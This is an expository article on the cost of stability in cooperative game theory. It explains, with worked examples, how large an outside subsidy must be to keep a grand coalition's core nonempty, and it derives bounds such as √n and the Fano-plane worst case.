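# How Large a Subsidy Keeps a Grand Coalition Together: Bounds on the Cost of Stability

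## Why members leave a joint project and what a subsidy changes

In cooperative game theory, the cost of stability is the smallest outside payment that keeps a whole group working together when some members could otherwise gain by leaving. Such a payment is needed because members will not always keep to the arrangement that creates the most value. Firms may earn most by pooling their databases, and hospitals may save most by sharing one machine, but however they divide the gain, some of them may still do better in a smaller group. A government or another interested party can then add money on the condition that nobody leaves.

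John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern founded cooperative game theory in 1944 to study how players increase benefits or reduce costs by forming coalitions (*On the closest balanced game*, 2026). Strass (2026), in *Cooperative Games*, distinguishes it from the rest of game theory by the role of binding agreements. Players in a noncooperative game cannot make binding agreements, though they may still cooperate when it benefits them. In a cooperative game, players form explicit coalitions, and each coalition earns a joint payoff that its members divide.

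### Players, coalitions and values

A cooperative game has a set of n players and a characteristic function v. A coalition S is any group of players, and v(S) is the value S can secure on its own. The grand coalition, written N, contains all n players. For example, three developers, A, B and C, could build a system together. In millions of dollars, each earns 0 alone, any two earn 80 together, and all three earn 100 together, so v({A}) = 0, v({A, B}) = 80 and v(N) = 100.

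A single number per coalition is enough only if the members can divide the value as they please. A and B, for example, can split their 80 as 40 and 40, or as 75 and 5. This property, called transferable utility, holds for money but not for the prestige of having finished first. The economist Debraj Ray treats it in his lecture notes as an important special case of a more general theory.

A game is superadditive if two coalitions with no member in common never lose value by merging: v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T). The developers' game is superadditive, since A and B earn 80 without C, C earns 0 alone, and the three earn 100 together. Strass gives a counterexample in which two groups of programmers who prefer different text editors finish their parts of a task in eight hours when working separately, but might not finish in that time as one team. In a superadditive game, no partition of the players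 into smaller groups is worth more than the grand coalition, so an outsider might want to keep it whole. However, each player cares about their own share, and superadditivity only concerns the total.

### Why no division of 100 holds

A payoff vector p lists what each player receives, and p(S) is the total received by the members of coalition S. Coalition S blocks p if v(S) > p(S), because its members could then leave and all be better off. If the developers split their 100 equally, A and B together receive 66⅔. They could earn 80 without C and take 40 each, so they block the equal split.

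The core is the set of payoff vectors that divide exactly v(N) and that no coalition blocks. Donald Gillies introduced the idea in 1953, and Lloyd Shapley later made it one of the central concepts of the field. In the developers' game the core is empty. However they divide the 100, at least one developer receives a third or more. The other two then share at most 66⅔, which is less than the 80 they could earn by themselves. An unequal split such as 50, 30 and 20 only changes which pairs object.

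Airiau, in *Cooperative Games*, works out the general case, in which all three players together earn 1 and every pair earns α. The core is nonempty only if α is at most 2/3. If the joint value is 100, an equal split gives each pair 66⅔, so pairs that could earn 60 or 65 on their own have no reason to leave. Pairs that could earn 80 do, even though they would produce less than the full group.

Leaving does not settle matters either. If A and B leave and take 40 each, C has nothing and can offer B a new partnership that pays B 50 and C 30. A then has nothing and can offer C 40 to switch. The developer left out always has a reason to make another offer, and while this continues the developers produce 80 instead of 100. An empty core means only that, however the 100 is divided, some pair could earn more by leaving. It does not determine which pair will form or whether all three will eventually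 reach an agreement.

When the core is nonempty, the proceeds can be divided so that no group can do better by leaving, but that division may not be fair. Strass describes 201 shoemakers, of whom 100 have each made one left shoe and 101 have each made one right shoe. A pair sells for $10. The only division in the core gives $10 to every owner of a left shoe and nothing to anyone else, because one right shoe is always left over.

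### Simple games and veto players

In a simple game, each coalition either wins (value 1) or loses (value 0), such as by passing or failing to pass a measure, and adding members never turns a win into a loss. For example, in a three-member committee that decides by majority, any two members win. A veto player is a player who belongs to every winning coalition, such as a chair who must consent to every decision.

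The core of a simple game is nonempty exactly when the game has a veto player. If there is no veto player, the others can still win without any given player, so a stable division of the 1 would have to give them at least 1 in total and leave that player with nothing. This applies to every player, so the payoffs would sum to 0 instead of 1. If there are veto players, they can share the whole 1 among themselves. Every winning coalition contains all of them, so it already receives 1 and cannot gain by leaving.

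In *The Core*, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham give the example of a parliament that has $100 million to distribute among four parties. In the first version, the core is empty. In a second version, which requires an 80% majority, parties A and B belong to every winning coalition, and any division of the full amount between them is in the core. A winning coalition also needs C or D, but either can replace the other, so neither can insist on a share. Changing the voting rule therefore makes the grand coalition stable, as a subsidy would, without outside money, but C and D receive nothing.

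### What an outside payment changes

Now suppose a foundation offers the three developers 20 if all of them stay. The grand coalition then has 120 to divide, while pairs still earn 80 and single developers 0. If each developer receives 40, every pair receives 80 in total, so no pair can gain by leaving.

A smaller payment would fail. Let a, b and c be the three payoffs. Stability requires a + b ≥ 80, a + c ≥ 80 and b + c ≥ 80. Adding these conditions gives 2(a + b + c) ≥ 240, so the developers need at least 120 in total. The joint project supplies 100, so the subsidy must cover the other 20. This is a simple case of a general method that uses balanced weights on coalitions. If the total is exactly 120, each pair must receive exactly 80, so the only stable division is 40 each. Each pair is then indifferent between staying and leaving, which counts as stable in the model, though a cautious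 payer would add a little more.

Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues (2018), in *Bounds on the Cost of Stabilizing a Cooperative Game*, define two measures from this construction. For a game G and a subsidy Δ ≥ 0, they form an adjusted game in which the grand coalition is worth v(N) + Δ and every other coalition keeps its old value. The additive cost of stability is the smallest Δ for which the adjusted game has a nonempty core, and the multiplicative cost of stability expresses the same thing as a ratio:

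CoS+(G) = min {Δ ≥ 0 : the adjusted game has a nonempty core}

CoS×(G) = (v(N) + CoS+(G)) / v(N)

For the developers, CoS+ is 20 and CoS× is 120/100 = 1.2. These minimums exist for every game because a payer could always give each player as much as the most valuable coalition earns, although that crude method would cost 200 here. Changing the currency multiplies CoS+ by the exchange rate but does not change CoS×, so CoS× is better for comparing projects of different sizes.

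How much the payer must add depends heavily on what pairs can do on their own. In the following table, the joint value is 100, the value of a single developer is 0, and the value of a pair varies.

| Value of each pair | Total needed for stability | CoS+ | CoS× | Value lost if one pair leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100 | 0 | 1 | 40 |
| 70 | 105 | 5 | 1.05 | 30 |
| 80 | 120 | 20 | 1.2 | 20 |
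| 90 | 135 | 35 | 1.35 | 10 |
| 100 | 150 | 50 | 1.5 | 0 |

The subsidy is largest where full cooperation adds least. At a pair value of 80, the payment equals the output it saves. At 90, the foundation would pay 35 to prevent a loss of 10, which makes sense only if it has another reason to want all three developers in one project or does not mind the developers keeping the difference. The cost of stability measures how large a subsidy is needed to keep the group together, but not whether that subsidy is worth paying.

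The same reasoning applies to shared costs. In an example from Bachrach and colleagues, three hospitals need X-ray equipment. A standard machine costs $5 million and serves two hospitals, while an advanced one costs $9 million and serves all three. If the hospitals buy the advanced machine without help, some pair pays at least $6 million and would rather buy a standard machine for itself. A mayor contributes $3 million, so each hospital pays $2 million and no pair gains by leaving. A subsidy of $1.5 million would have been enough, because each hospital would then pay $2.5 million and a pair would pay $5 million, the same as it would pay alone.

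Strass restates the hospitals' problem in terms of savings relative to each buying its own machine. A pair saves 5, all three save 6, and the necessary subsidy is again 1.5. The ratio, however, depends on whether the problem is stated in savings or costs. In the savings version, CoS× is 7.5/6 = 1.25, whereas in the cost version the usual ratio is the share of the bill that the hospitals can cover themselves, 7.5/9, or about 83%. Any percentage quoted for a subsidy therefore needs a stated base.

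### What the model assumes about the payer and the members

The payer stands outside the game. If the developers raised the 20 among themselves, and a pair that left could escape the levy, the three would be back to dividing 100 and some pair would again fall short of 80. (A tax or penalty that also reaches those who leave is a different instrument.)

The foundation pays the subsidy only if everyone stays, so it must be able to tell whether anyone has left. If it instead gave each developer a third of the 20 whether or not they stayed, A and B would keep their shares when they left and would have as much reason to leave as before.

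The members may divide the joint value and the payment however they like. If a contract already assigns the 100 as 50 to A, 30 to B and 20 to C, and the foundation can only top these amounts up, the subsidy has to be larger. B and C still need 80 between them, and A keeps at least 50, so the total rises to 130 and the subsidy to 30. With a free division, 20 would have been enough. CoS+ is a minimum over all divisions, so a payer who has to respect existing shares may have to pay more.

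Finally, the model assumes that subgroups can make binding deals. The 80 that A and B could earn together is a serious alternative only if each trusts the other to honour the agreement. If B expects A to renege, B may stay for less than 40, and CoS+ then overstates what the payer needs to spend. The model also assumes that A and B can earn the 80 whatever C does next.

### Where the idea came from

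Researchers on cost sharing studied the problem for years before it got its present name. They asked how much of the cost of a shared facility its users can cover without giving some of them a reason to build their own, and treated the rest as a subsidy. Bachrach and colleagues, in their survey of this literature, mention a 2005 scheme by Devanur, Mihail and Vazirani for a class of facility location problems. The scheme recovers at least 46.2% of the total cost and gives users no reason to misreport what the service is worth to them.

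Economists have defined the same quantity in other terms. *The relative interior of the base polyhedron and the core* (Zhao, 2001) uses a "minimum no-blocking payoff", the smallest total at which no coalition objects. For the three developers it is 120. *An Extension of the Core Solution Concept* (Gómez, 2003) defines the smallest factor by which the value of the grand coalition must grow for the core to become nonempty, and notes the connection to Zhao's work. This factor is the same as CoS×. In one of Gómez's examples, each agent earns 1 alone, any pair earns 5 and all three earn 7. The factor is then 15/14, which gives the agents 2.5 each. In place of a benefactor, Gómez pictured players who take out a loan, agree on a division of the enlarged total and repay the loan in proportion to their shares, or a regulator who makes smaller coalitions more costly to form.

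Camelia Bejan and Juan Camilo Gómez returned to the idea of a regulator in *Core extensions for non-balanced TU-games* (2009), where taxes on the individual players finance the subsidy. Independently, in the same year, Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues published *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games*, in which an outside party pays the subsidy. The term "cost of stability" comes from this paper and a short conference version that preceded it. The 2018 article combines these results with those of two later conference papers, with sharper bounds, and supplies most of the general theorems now in use.

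The cost of stability is easy to confuse with the "price of stability", which compares the best equilibrium of a noncooperative game with the best possible outcome and involves no payment. Monderer and Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that an outside party can sometimes steer the players of a noncooperative game to a chosen outcome by promising payments that it never has to make, because they fall due only if somebody deviates. A subsidy to a grand coalition is different because the payer owes the money exactly when the coalition stays together.

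## How the smallest sufficient subsidy is calculated

For the three developers, adding up what the pairs could earn on their own gave a required total of 120. The general version of this calculation is a linear program, which makes one sum as small as possible while keeping other sums above fixed limits:

minimize p(N)

subject to p(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S, including N

The unknowns are the n payoffs, and CoS+ is the smallest p(N) that satisfies the constraints, minus v(N). The developers' program has seven constraints: one for each developer, one for each pair and one for all three. Payoffs of 40 each satisfy all seven.

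That shows only that 120 is enough. To show that no smaller total would do, multiply each coalition's constraint by a nonnegative weight δ_S and add the results. Suppose that, for each player, the weights of the coalitions containing that player sum to 1. Each payoff then counts exactly once in the sum, so

p(N) = Σ δ_S p(S) ≥ Σ δ_S v(S)

Weights with this property are called balanced, and any set of balanced weights gives a lower bound on the total the players must receive. For the developers, a weight of ½ on each pair gives (80 + 80 + 80)/2 = 120.

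Finding the balanced weights that give the highest such total is also a linear program, the dual of the first one. By the duality theorem of linear programming, the two programs have the same optimal value, so the best lower bound equals the true minimum. Anyone can therefore confirm that a proposed subsidy is the smallest sufficient one without repeating the search, by checking that its payoffs satisfy every constraint and that a set of balanced weights gives the same total.

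Olga Bondareva in 1963 and Lloyd Shapley in 1967 independently used balanced weights to determine when a core is nonempty. By the Bondareva–Shapley theorem, this happens exactly when Σ δ_S v(S) ≤ v(N) for all balanced weights. Bachrach and colleagues derive from it a closed formula for the cost of stability:

CoS×(G) = (1/v(N)) · max Σ δ_S v(S), where the maximum is over all balanced weights δ

A weight of 1 on the grand coalition and 0 on every other coalition is balanced and gives v(N), so the ratio is never below 1.

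### Balanced weights as part-time work

Balanced weights can be read as a division of time. Each player has one unit of time to divide among coalitions, all members of S give it the same fraction δ_S, and S earns that fraction of v(S). If every developer spends half the year in each of two pairs, the three pairs earn 40 each, or 120 in total. This is the best part-time arrangement, and it earns 20 more than the 100 the developers earn by working together all year, so the subsidy is 20. Laplace Mermoud and Popoli (2024), in *Combinatorics on Social Configurations*, call the weighted sum the efficiency of an arrangement. In their terms, the core is nonempty if and only if the grand coalition is among the most efficient arrangements.

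However, no real timetable would earn the developers 120. If A works with B until June and with C afterwards, then B is free only in the second half of the year and C only in the first, so B and C never meet. At any given moment the working groups form a partition of the players, and in a superadditive game no partition earns more than the grand coalition. The subsidy has to be this large because each pair can threaten to leave full-time, and the payer must deter all three pairs at once, even though only one pair could actually leave.

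In their 2009 paper, Bachrach and colleagues show that the smallest sufficient subsidy is at least the amount by which the best partition's total value exceeds the grand coalition's, but that it can be larger. For the developers, that amount is 0, but the subsidy needed is 20.

If a game is not superadditive, a partition of the players may be enough to determine the smallest subsidy. *On the closest balanced game* gives estimated profits for four companies, which earn 100 together. Company 1 would earn 32 alone, and the other three would earn 88 without it, so the four need at least 120 to stay together. Payoffs of 32, 30, 38 and 20 satisfy all 15 constraints, so 120 is also enough and the subsidy is 20. This subsidy would pay for an inefficient arrangement, since the companies would earn 20 more in total if company 1 left.

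### The rule for three players

Some balanced weights are averages of others, and an average cannot exceed the largest of the values that go into it. It is therefore enough to check the minimal balanced collections, which are sets of coalitions that can carry balanced weights but stop being able to if any coalition is removed. With three players there are only six:

- the grand coalition
- the three single players
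- a pair and the remaining player, in three versions
- all three pairs, with a weight of ½ each

The first five of these are partitions, so in a superadditive game none of them is worth more than v(N). Only the three pairs can make a subsidy necessary. Writing v12 for the value of players 1 and 2 together, and so on, the exact rule is

CoS+ = max{0, (v12 + v13 + v23)/2 − v(N)}

For the developers this is 240/2 − 100 = 20, as before.

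The rule also applies when the pairs could earn different amounts. Suppose A and B could earn 90, A and C 80, and B and C 60, while all three together still earn 100. The required total is (90 + 80 + 60)/2 = 115, so the subsidy is 15. When the total is 115, each pair must receive exactly what it could earn on its own, so each developer receives 115 minus what the other two could earn. A receives 55, B receives 35 and C receives 25. If one pair could earn 10 more, the subsidy would rise by 5, because that pair has a weight of ½.

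No pair in a superadditive game earns more than v(N), so Bachrach and colleagues conclude that CoS× is at most 3/2 for three players. With more players it can be higher, but never exceeds √n.

If each of the three pairs earns only 60, half their sum is 90, so an outsider could take 10 from the joint project before any pair had a reason to leave. Zou, Uetz and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Solutions for Maximizing Shareable Costs*, study this margin for groups that share costs, partly because it determines the highest tax the full group could bear without breaking up.

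### When only the size of a coalition matters

In some games the players are interchangeable, so every coalition of k players has the same value v_k. The general formula then reduces to

CoS× = (n/v_n) · max v_k/k, where the maximum is over all sizes k from 1 to n

To prove this, let r be the highest value per member across all coalition sizes, and let k be a size that reaches it. If every player receives r, a coalition of s players receives s·r, which is at least v_s because r is at least v_s/s. A total payment of n·r is therefore enough.

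If the total is less than n·r, the average payoff is below r. The k lowest-paid players have an average payoff no higher than this, so together they receive less than k·r = v_k. They would do better by leaving, so no total below n·r is stable. Dividing n·r by v_n gives the formula.

The proof applies whether or not the game is superadditive. A group of this kind needs no subsidy exactly when value per member is highest in the full group, or at least as high there as at any other size. It is not enough that each new member adds something. In the following superadditive game with six players, the fifth and sixth members each add 10:

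| Coalition size | Value | Value per member |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 |
| 3 | 45 | 15 |
| 4 | 100 | 25 |
| 5 | 110 | 22 |
| 6 | 120 | 20 |

Four players could earn 25 each on their own, so each of the six must receive 25. The total is 150, the subsidy is 30 and CoS× is 1.25. Groups of four make a subsidy necessary here because the two remaining players cannot form another group of four. Groups of three could never do so in a superadditive game, because six players can form two such groups, so v_6 is at least twice v_3. The same holds for any group size that divides n evenly.

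### Rescaling values and adding to them

In the closed formula, a change of currency multiplies both the weighted sum and v(N) by the exchange rate, so CoS× stays the same.

Adding a constant to every coalition's value, by contrast, can make a subsidy necessary, because two players who separate each receive the constant, while the grand coalition receives it only once. In an example from Bachrach and colleagues, two players earn 0 each alone and 1 together, so they need no subsidy. If every coalition earns 1 more, the players earn 1 each alone and 2 together, and they still need no subsidy. If every coalition instead earns 2 more than its original value, they earn 2 each alone and 3 together. Stability then requires a total payment of 4, so the subsidy is 1 and CoS× is 4/3.

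If players keep their extra income whichever coalition they join, CoS+ does not change. Suppose each of the three developers also earns 50 from another business. Each pair then earns 180, and all three together earn 250. Stability requires a total of 270, so the subsidy is still 20, but CoS× falls from 1.2 to 1.08. A low ratio may therefore only reflect income that the joint project did not produce.

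### Calculating the subsidy for many players

A game with n players has 2ⁿ − 1 coalitions, and the linear program has one constraint for each. Three players give 7 constraints, 20 give just over a million, and 50 give more than a quadrillion. Listing that many coalition values is infeasible, so the calculation is practical for large games only if a short description, such as a list of voting weights or a map of a network, determines the value of every coalition.

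Checking every minimal balanced collection is even slower. Seven players can form 127 coalitions but 132,422,036 minimal balanced collections, according to *On the closest balanced game*. Bludov and Zuev (2025) prove in *Enumerating Minimal Balanced Collections* that the number for n players is close to 2^(n² − n + 1)/n! when n is large, and that no minimal balanced collection has more than n members. In a 50-player game, at most 50 coalitions and their weights are therefore enough to prove that no smaller subsidy would work, although finding the right ones may be hard.

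A better approach is to look for one violated constraint at a time. For a proposed payoff vector p, the deficit of coalition S is v(S) − p(S), the amount by which S could improve its total by leaving. If the largest deficit is zero or less, p is stable. Otherwise, p violates the constraint for the coalition with the largest deficit. Computer scientists call a procedure that either accepts a proposal or returns a violated constraint a separation oracle.

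The developers' case shows how few constraints may be necessary:

1. Start with only the requirement that payoffs are nonnegative and add up to at least 100. One of the cheapest proposals is 100 for A and nothing for the others. B and C have a deficit of 80, so add their constraint.
2. The next proposal could be 20 for A and 40 each for B and C. A and B are now short by 20, so add their constraint too.
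3. A proposal of 20, 60 and 20 satisfies both of these constraints, but A and C are short by 40.
4. With all three pair constraints in place, the cheapest proposal is 40 each. No coalition has a positive deficit, so the calculation is finished.

With many players, this procedure could need very many rounds, but the ellipsoid method guarantees a limit. For a given subsidy Δ, it begins with an ellipsoid, a stretched ball in n dimensions, large enough to contain any stable payoff vector that the subsidy could pay for. It then tests the centre. If some coalition has a positive deficit there, the method discards the half of the ellipsoid in which that coalition would receive even less, and encloses the rest in a smaller ellipsoid. It repeats this until either a centre passes the test or the ellipsoid is so small that Δ cannot be enough. The number of rounds grows polynomially, meaning no faster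 than a fixed power of the length of the input.

Bachrach and colleagues use this method to prove that, for games with a short description, an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether a given Δ is sufficient if the largest deficit can be found in polynomial time. The payer can then narrow down CoS+ by trying larger and smaller values of Δ.

Whether such a test exists depends on the game. When a coalition's value depends only on its size, the coalition of size k whose payoff falls furthest short of its value always consists of the k lowest-paid players, so after sorting the payoffs it is enough to check n coalitions. In weighted voting games, the calculation is hard in general if the weights are large. Calculating CoS+ also shows whether the core is empty, because CoS+ is zero exactly when the core is not empty. Zou and colleagues point out that for some games, including a version of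 the travelling salesperson problem, even deciding whether the core is empty is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

Some calculations are hard even for a group that needs no subsidy. Suppose several towns build the cheapest network that links them all to a supplier. A standard algorithm for finding that network also produces a stable division of its cost. But Zou and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to calculate the most that the towns could be charged in total before some smaller group would prefer to build its own network. If no town may receive money, their method quickly finds charges that raise at least half of the maximum.

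## The worst case when working together always pays

Calculating the exact subsidy requires the value of every coalition, or a rule that determines all of them, but a payer who knows much less can still calculate an upper bound. In a superadditive game, n players never need more than √n times their joint value in total to stay together, whatever the smaller coalitions could earn. For 100 players, that total is ten times the joint value. The players earn the joint value themselves by working together, so the subsidy is at most nine times that value.

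### When every player can earn everything alone

Suppose first that a game is only monotone, meaning that adding members never lowers a coalition's value. Then no coalition earns more than v(N), so if every player receives v(N), no group can gain by leaving. These payments total n·v(N), so CoS× is at most n.

Bachrach and colleagues show that this ceiling cannot be lower. In their example, every coalition earns 1, whatever its size, so any player who receives less than 1 leaves. For instance, five plumbers might each be able to do one job a day for 100 when working alone, but only one such job a day between them when working as a team. Keeping the team together would take 500 a day, but the team would earn only 100.

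A subsidy of 400 a day to keep the plumbers together would be wasteful, since they earn 500 by working separately. Superadditivity rules out such games because it requires two plumbers who merge to earn at least 200. When values are nonnegative, it also implies monotonicity, because a larger coalition earns at least what the smaller one does plus what the added members could earn by themselves.

### Why only overlapping coalitions matter

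The closed formula for CoS× uses the highest total Σ δ_S v(S) that any balanced weights can reach. Shapley (1967), in *On balanced sets and cores*, proved that in a superadditive game, some balanced weights with the highest total are positive only on coalitions that pairwise intersect, meaning that any two of them have a member in common. Most balanced weights can therefore be ignored when finding the highest total.

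In their 2009 paper, Bachrach and colleagues prove this by moving weight. Suppose S and T have no member in common but both have positive weight, and let ε be the smaller of the two weights. Lower both weights by ε and raise the weight of S ∪ T by ε. Each member of S or T loses ε in one coalition and gains it in another, so the weights are still balanced. The total changes by

ε · (v(S ∪ T) − v(S) − v(T))

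which is never negative in a superadditive game. In the part-time reading of balanced weights, two teams that do not share anyone can spend some of their time as one team without earning less.

A move could create a new pair of disjoint coalitions, so the proof must also show that the moves eventually end. Suppose all coalitions are listed from smallest to largest, with a 1 for each that has positive weight and a 0 for the rest. Every move changes the 1 for S or T to a 0, and the only 0 it can change to a 1 is the one for S ∪ T, which comes later in the list. The digits therefore form a binary number that gets smaller with every move, so the moves must end, and when they do, no two coalitions with positive weight are disjoint.

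With four players, for example, a weight of ⅓ on each of the six pairs is balanced, since each player belongs to three pairs. But 12 and 34 are disjoint, as are 13 and 24, and 14 and 23. Merging each pair with its complement moves all the weight to the grand coalition, so this collection never makes a subsidy necessary. The three developers' pairs can't be merged this way because any two of them overlap.

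### The proof of the √n bound

If W is the sum of weights δ_S of the kind Shapley described, then Σ δ_S v(S) is at most W·v(N), because no coalition earns more than v(N). CoS× is therefore at most W. Bachrach and colleagues then use the sizes of the coalitions with positive weight to prove that W cannot exceed √n.

Suppose one of these coalitions, T, has at most √n members. For each member of T, the weights of the coalitions containing that member add up to exactly 1, so summing over all members of T gives |T|. Every coalition with positive weight overlaps T, so this sum includes its weight at least once. Therefore W ≤ |T| ≤ √n.

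Now suppose that all of them have more than √n members. For each of the n players, add up the weights of the coalitions that contain this player. The result is n. It includes the weight of each coalition once for every member, so

n = Σ δ_S |S| > √n · W

and W is less than √n.

If the smallest coalition with positive weight has k members, the same two counts limit W to the smaller of k and n/k. Because k is a whole number, even the highest of these limits can be below √n. For seven players, the limit is 1 if k is 1, 2 if k is 2, 7/3 if k is 3, and at most 7/4 if k is larger. Seven players therefore never need more than 7/3 (about 2.33) of their joint value, while √7 is about 2.65.

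The theorem also covers games that are not superadditive, provided that the total needed for stability is compared with the value of the players' best partition. Raising each coalition's value to the most its members could earn by splitting into separate teams gives a superadditive game with the same stable payoff vectors, so Bachrach and colleagues obtain the same bound for it. The five plumbers earn 500 in their best partition and need 500 for stability, so by this measure the ratio is 1, and the earlier factor of 5 came entirely from the inefficiency of the team.

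### Seven firms and the Fano plane

Some games come close to the ceiling. Let seven firms, numbered 1 to 7, earn 90 together, and suppose that each of the following groups of three could also earn the full 90 by itself:

123, 145, 167, 246, 257, 347, 356

A coalition that contains one of these triples earns 90, and any other coalition earns 0. Any two triples share exactly one firm, so two separate coalitions can never both earn 90. The game is therefore superadditive.

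Each triple must receive at least 90. Since each firm belongs to three triples, adding the seven conditions counts every payoff three times:

3 · p(N) ≥ 7 · 90 = 630

The firms therefore need at least 210, and this is enough because paying each firm 30 gives every triple exactly 90. The subsidy is 120, or 4/3 of the joint value, and CoS× is 210/90 = 7/3. Because seven players never need more than this, the game is a worst case for its size.

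Without the subsidy, an equal split would give each firm about 13, so a triple that could earn 90 would receive less than 39. With the subsidy, equal payoffs are the only stable division. If the total is 210, every triple must receive exactly 90, so the three triples that contain firm 1 receive 270 between them. This sum counts firm 1 three times and every other firm once, so it equals 210 plus twice firm 1's payoff. Firm 1 must therefore receive 30, and the same argument applies to the other six firms.

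The seven triples are the lines of the Fano plane, the smallest finite projective plane. In a projective plane of order q, any two lines cross at a single point, each line has q + 1 points on it, and q + 1 lines pass through each point. The plane has as many lines as points, namely q² + q + 1 of each. In the game built from a plane, the players are the points, and a coalition earns 1 if it contains a whole line and 0 otherwise.

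The calculation is the same as for the seven firms. Adding the conditions for all lines gives (q + 1)·p(N) ≥ q² + q + 1, and payoffs of 1/(q + 1) each reach this minimum, so

CoS× = (q² + q + 1)/(q + 1) = q + 1/(q + 1)

The number of players n lies between q² and (q + 1)², so √n lies between q and q + 1, and CoS× is less than 1 below √n. With 13 players (q = 3), CoS× is 3.25 and the upper bound √n is about 3.61. With 57 players (q = 7), they are 7.125 and about 7.55. An upper bound that grows more slowly than √n therefore could not hold for all superadditive games.

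These examples exist only for some group sizes. According to *Non-intersecting Ryser hypergraphs* (2018), mathematicians know of projective planes only for orders that are powers of a prime, and whether others exist is an open problem. However, adding players who contribute nothing to any coalition makes a group larger without changing the subsidy. Three such firms could join the seven from the Fano plane, so the worst case for ten firms is at least 7/3.

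The planes also have the highest CoS× possible for coalitions of their size. A theorem by Füredi, which *Looms* (2023) uses in a problem about intersecting sets, implies that CoS× is at most r − 1 + 1/r if the smallest groups able to earn everything all have r members and every two of them share a member. A plane whose lines have r points reaches this bound. For groups of three, the bound is 7/3, however many players the game has.

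### When members are interchangeable

If a coalition's value depends only on its size, the ceiling is much lower. For a superadditive game of this kind, Bachrach and colleagues prove that

CoS× ≤ 2n/(n + 1)

so the subsidy is always smaller than the joint value. The proof starts from the formula for interchangeable players, in which CoS× is the largest value of (n/v_n)·(v_k/k) over all coalition sizes k.

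If k is more than half of n, then k is at least (n + 1)/2. Since v_k is at most v_n, the expression is at most n/k, which is at most 2n/(n + 1).

If k is at most n/2, the players can form at least two separate groups of size k. Let m be the largest number of such groups, so n/k is less than m + 1. By superadditivity, v_n is at least m·v_k, so the expression is at most n/(km). This is less than (m + 1)/m, which is at most 3/2 because m is at least 2. For three or more players, 2n/(n + 1) is at least 3/2, so the bound holds. For two players, k must be 1 and the expression is at most 1, so the bound holds again.

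Simple majority voting reaches the bound when n is odd. A coalition of (n + 1)/2 members wins the whole value, so each member must receive 2/(n + 1) of it, and the payments total 2n/(n + 1). For even n, a majority needs n/2 + 1 members, and the same argument gives a worst case of 2n/(n + 2). For example, four interchangeable members never need more than 4/3 of the value, compared with 3/2 for three.

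Seven firms that decide by majority need 7/4 of their joint value to stay together, while the seven in the Fano plane need 7/3. In both games, 64 coalitions can earn the full joint value, exactly half of all subsets of the seven firms. Under majority rule, these are the coalitions of four or more. In the Fano game, seven triples replace seven of the groups of four. For example, firms 1, 2 and 3 can earn everything, and firms 4, 5, 6 and 7 can earn nothing. This change alone raises the subsidy from 0.75 to 1.33 times the joint value.

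### Exact worst cases for small groups

Any collection of pairwise intersecting coalitions with balanced weights defines a game in which a coalition earns 1 if it contains one of the coalitions in the collection and 0 otherwise. Two coalitions with no members in common can never both earn 1, so the game is superadditive. Keeping the grand coalition together takes a total payout of at least the sum of the weights. The exact worst case for n players is therefore the largest sum that such weights can have.

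For four players, the worst case is 5/3. It comes from a balanced collection given as an example in *Minimal balanced collections and their application to core stability and other topics* (Laplace Mermoud, Grabisch and Sudhölter, 2023). Coalitions 12, 13 and 14 each have weight ⅓, and 234 has weight ⅔. Player 1 needs only one partner, whereas the other three can do without player 1 only by all joining together. The stable payoffs are ⅔ for player 1 and ⅓ for each of the others.

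With five players, the two counts in the √n proof allow a total of 2, but no game reaches it. A total above 5/3 requires at least one pair, because otherwise every coalition has at least three members. But pairs also limit the total. If the pair 12 has positive weight, adding up the weights for players 1 and 2 counts it twice, so W is at most 2 minus its weight. The best compromise uses two pairs with combined weight a. Then W is at most 2 − a/2 and at most (5 + a)/3, and these limits meet at 9/5 when a is 2/5. Other choices of pairs give less. The coalitions 12, 13, 145, 234 and 235 reach 9/5, with weights of 1/5, 1/5, 3/5, 2/5 and 2/5. The corresponding payoffs are 3/5 for player 1, 2/5 each for players 2 and 3, and 1/5 each for players 4 and 5.

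| Players | √n | Worst case, interchangeable members: 2n/(n + 1) | Exact worst case, any superadditive game | Coalitions that produce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.73 | 1.50 | 3/2 = 1.50 | 12, 13, 23 |
| 5 | 2.24 | 1.67 | 9/5 = 1.80 | 12, 13, 145, 234, 235 |
| 7 | 2.65 | 1.75 | 7/3 ≈ 2.33 | the seven lines of the Fano plane |

The worst case for six players is 2. It comes from removing firm 7 from the Fano plane, along with the three triples that contain it. This leaves the triples 123, 145, 246 and 356, which form a truncated projective plane. Each of the six firms belongs to two of these triples, so weights of ½ on each triple are balanced and add up to 2.

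### What makes a group expensive to hold together

The weights of the coalitions containing any given player sum to 1, so summing over all players gives n = Σ δ_S |S|. W therefore equals n divided by the average coalition size, weighted by δ_S. Smaller coalitions mean a larger subsidy, as long as each can still earn nearly as much as the grand coalition.

The coalitions have to overlap, which limits how large the subsidy can get. Small coalitions can overlap most simply by all sharing one player, but then the coalitions' weights sum to 1 and no subsidy is necessary. That player, called a veto player if the game is simple, can hold the group together by taking most of the value. The subsidy is large only when many small coalitions overlap in different members, so that no player is essential. In the Fano plane, any two of the seven triples share a firm, but no firm is in more than three of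 them.

The value of these coalitions matters just as much. If each triple of the seven firms could earn only 60 of the 90, paying each firm 20 would be enough, and the subsidy would fall from 120 to 50. If each triple could earn 45, the subsidy would be 15. If each could earn no more than 3/7 of the joint value, or about 39, an equal split would satisfy every triple without a subsidy.

As with the three developers, the subsidy is largest where full cooperation adds least. Three of the seven firms would earn the same 90 as all seven, so whoever pays the subsidy of 120 gets no extra output for it.

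Few groups are likely to have this structure, because it requires many different subgroups that could each take nearly everything, although no two non-overlapping subgroups could do so at once. The closest fit is a contest for something indivisible, such as control of a company. But even there, the rule that decides who wins usually lowers the upper bound on CoS×, which is always less than 2 in superadditive weighted voting games.

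### A ceiling rather than a forecast

The √n bound must hold for every superadditive game with n players, so a single game that needs a large subsidy is enough to keep it high. It does not imply that a larger group usually needs a larger subsidy. Suppose an eighth firm joins the seven, and no coalition can earn anything without it. The bound rises from 2.65 to 2.83, but the subsidy falls from 120 to 0, because the eighth firm can now receive the whole 90 and no coalition can gain by leaving.

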